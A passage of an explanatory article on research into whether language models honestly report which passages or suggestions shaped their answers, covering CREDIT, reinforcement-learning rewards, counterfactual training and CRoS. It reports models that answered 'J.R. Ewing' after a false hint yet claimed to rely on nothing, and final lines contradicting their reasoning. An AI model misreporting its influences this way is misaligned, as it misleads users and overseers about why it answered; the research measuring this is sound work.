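In most of the omissions, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. In one case, a user wrongly suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model had answered "Bobby Ewing" every time without the suggestion, but after seeing it, the model answered "J.R. Ewing" and reported that it had relied on nothing.

The training transferred poorly to notes in the system prompt, which is text that a developer adds before the user's message. Balanced accuracy on these notes rose from 0.62 to 0.63, and the trained model failed to credit 72% of the influential ones. Adding system prompts to the list of sources in the instruction hardly helped. Zhou and colleagues did not train on these notes, so it isn't clear whether more varied training examples would fix this.

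Training also made the model's final "RELIED ON" line contradict its reasoning more often. The model often drafts this line in its reasoning, and the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of these responses after training, up from 2% before. For example, a false tag in one question named Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramón Mercader assassinated (it was Leon Trotsky). The model wrote in its reasoning that it had relied on the tag, but its final line was "none".

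### What a correct "none" means

Even a correct report may not tell a reader what produced the answer. CREDIT labels passages only by removing them and checking whether the answer changes, so a passage that confirms what the model already knows counts as non-influential, even if the model used it or would have followed an altered version. Zhou and colleagues state that this label means only that no change in the answer was measured, and that the model may still have used the information internally.

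The model is prompted to write "none" if it answered from its "own knowledge alone", but the training label means only that the model would usually have given the same answer without the information. Because of the prompt's wording, a reader could easily take "none" as evidence that the model recalled the date, which the label can't establish.

The labels also describe a tendency over several runs, which may not match what happened in a particular run. Annotators found two responses in which the model's reasoning deferred to the information, although three of the four runs without it had given the same answer. The rule counted crediting the information as false in both cases, but the credit may have been accurate for those runs.

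### Accurate reports without introspection

A model could accurately report its dependence on sources without any access to its own computation. It could learn from the training examples that it usually needs sources for obscure questions and rarely for easy ones, then base its report on how hard the question looks.

Zhou and colleagues gave a classifier only the question and the suggested answer, and had it predict which matching answers the suggestion had influenced. Its AUROC was 0.78. Adding the model's own report raised this to 0.87, so the report contained extra information. However, when the classifier was also given whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 0.91, and the model's report added only 0.03. Someone outside the model could therefore predict most of what the report revealed.

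Zhou and colleagues therefore claim that the reports are accurate, not that the model introspects. Evidence of introspection would have to come from cases where nothing in the question or the information predicts the influence. Suppose a model is given the same question and passage twice and answers correctly both times, but researchers can show that it used the passage only once. A report based on the question's difficulty would be the same both times, while an introspective one should differ.

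The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the answer would change if a passage were removed. It matters more when the model is given new kinds of questions or information, because a learned shortcut may then stop working.

### Rewards for mentioning what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use reinforcement learning to improve free-form explanations. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. In one example, the model must say why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

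Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the decision and $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward is 1 when $M = I$ and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no reward if it hides an influence or claims one that didn't exist. Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a dataset. Training two 8-billion-parameter models raised this correlation from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a dataset not used in training. If half of the insertions were influential and both errors were equally common, a correlation of 0.664 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 0.83.

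Cheah and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had affected its decision. The correlation between its predictions and the real effects rose above 0.66, but its explanations still rarely mentioned the influential words. As in CREDIT's finding about reasoning and final answers, a model that had learned to report influence in one place did not start reporting it in another.

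The balance of examples seems important for this reward. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of it on Qwen3-8B, and balanced accuracy stayed at 0.51. The suggestion did not influence about 79% of the responses during training, so a model that never credited it already received about 79% of the possible reward. Their version left out several parts of the original method, including the balancing, and they draw no conclusion about how well the original method works.

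In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict what the first would answer if the question changed, for example if a cue such as a professor's opinion were removed. Training raised prediction accuracy by 35 points for such cues, but by 2 points for more general changes to the question. It also did not transfer from cues that favour an answer to cues that argue against one.

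CREDIT's rule can also miss a passage's influence on an answer. A passage may support 1941 as the year the bridge fell but contain details that lead the model to recall the correct year and answer "1940". The rule would still label the passage non-influential, because it supports a different answer.

Developers can also try to make a model rely on the reasoning it reports, rather than make its report describe the process more accurately. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the steps of a model's written reasoning and rewards the model if its original answer was correct and the shuffling makes that answer less probable. This favours reasoning that the answer depends on. In tests on puzzles, the trained model acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that had changed its answer, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative. The test counted only those hints, so a model that acknowledged every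 hint would have scored 100%. The experiments did not involve retrieval.

### Running the model again

A developer who can run the model again doesn't have to rely on its reports. Zhou and colleagues found that one extra run without the suggestion matched their four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is slightly inflated because the extra run was one of the four used for the labels, but it is well above the 0.86 that CREDIT achieved.

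A trained report takes less computation than checking passages separately, because it comes with the answer. Checking five passages would take at least five more runs for every answer. A reader who receives only a finished explanation can't run these checks at all. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model as well, because their trained models still make both kinds of error.
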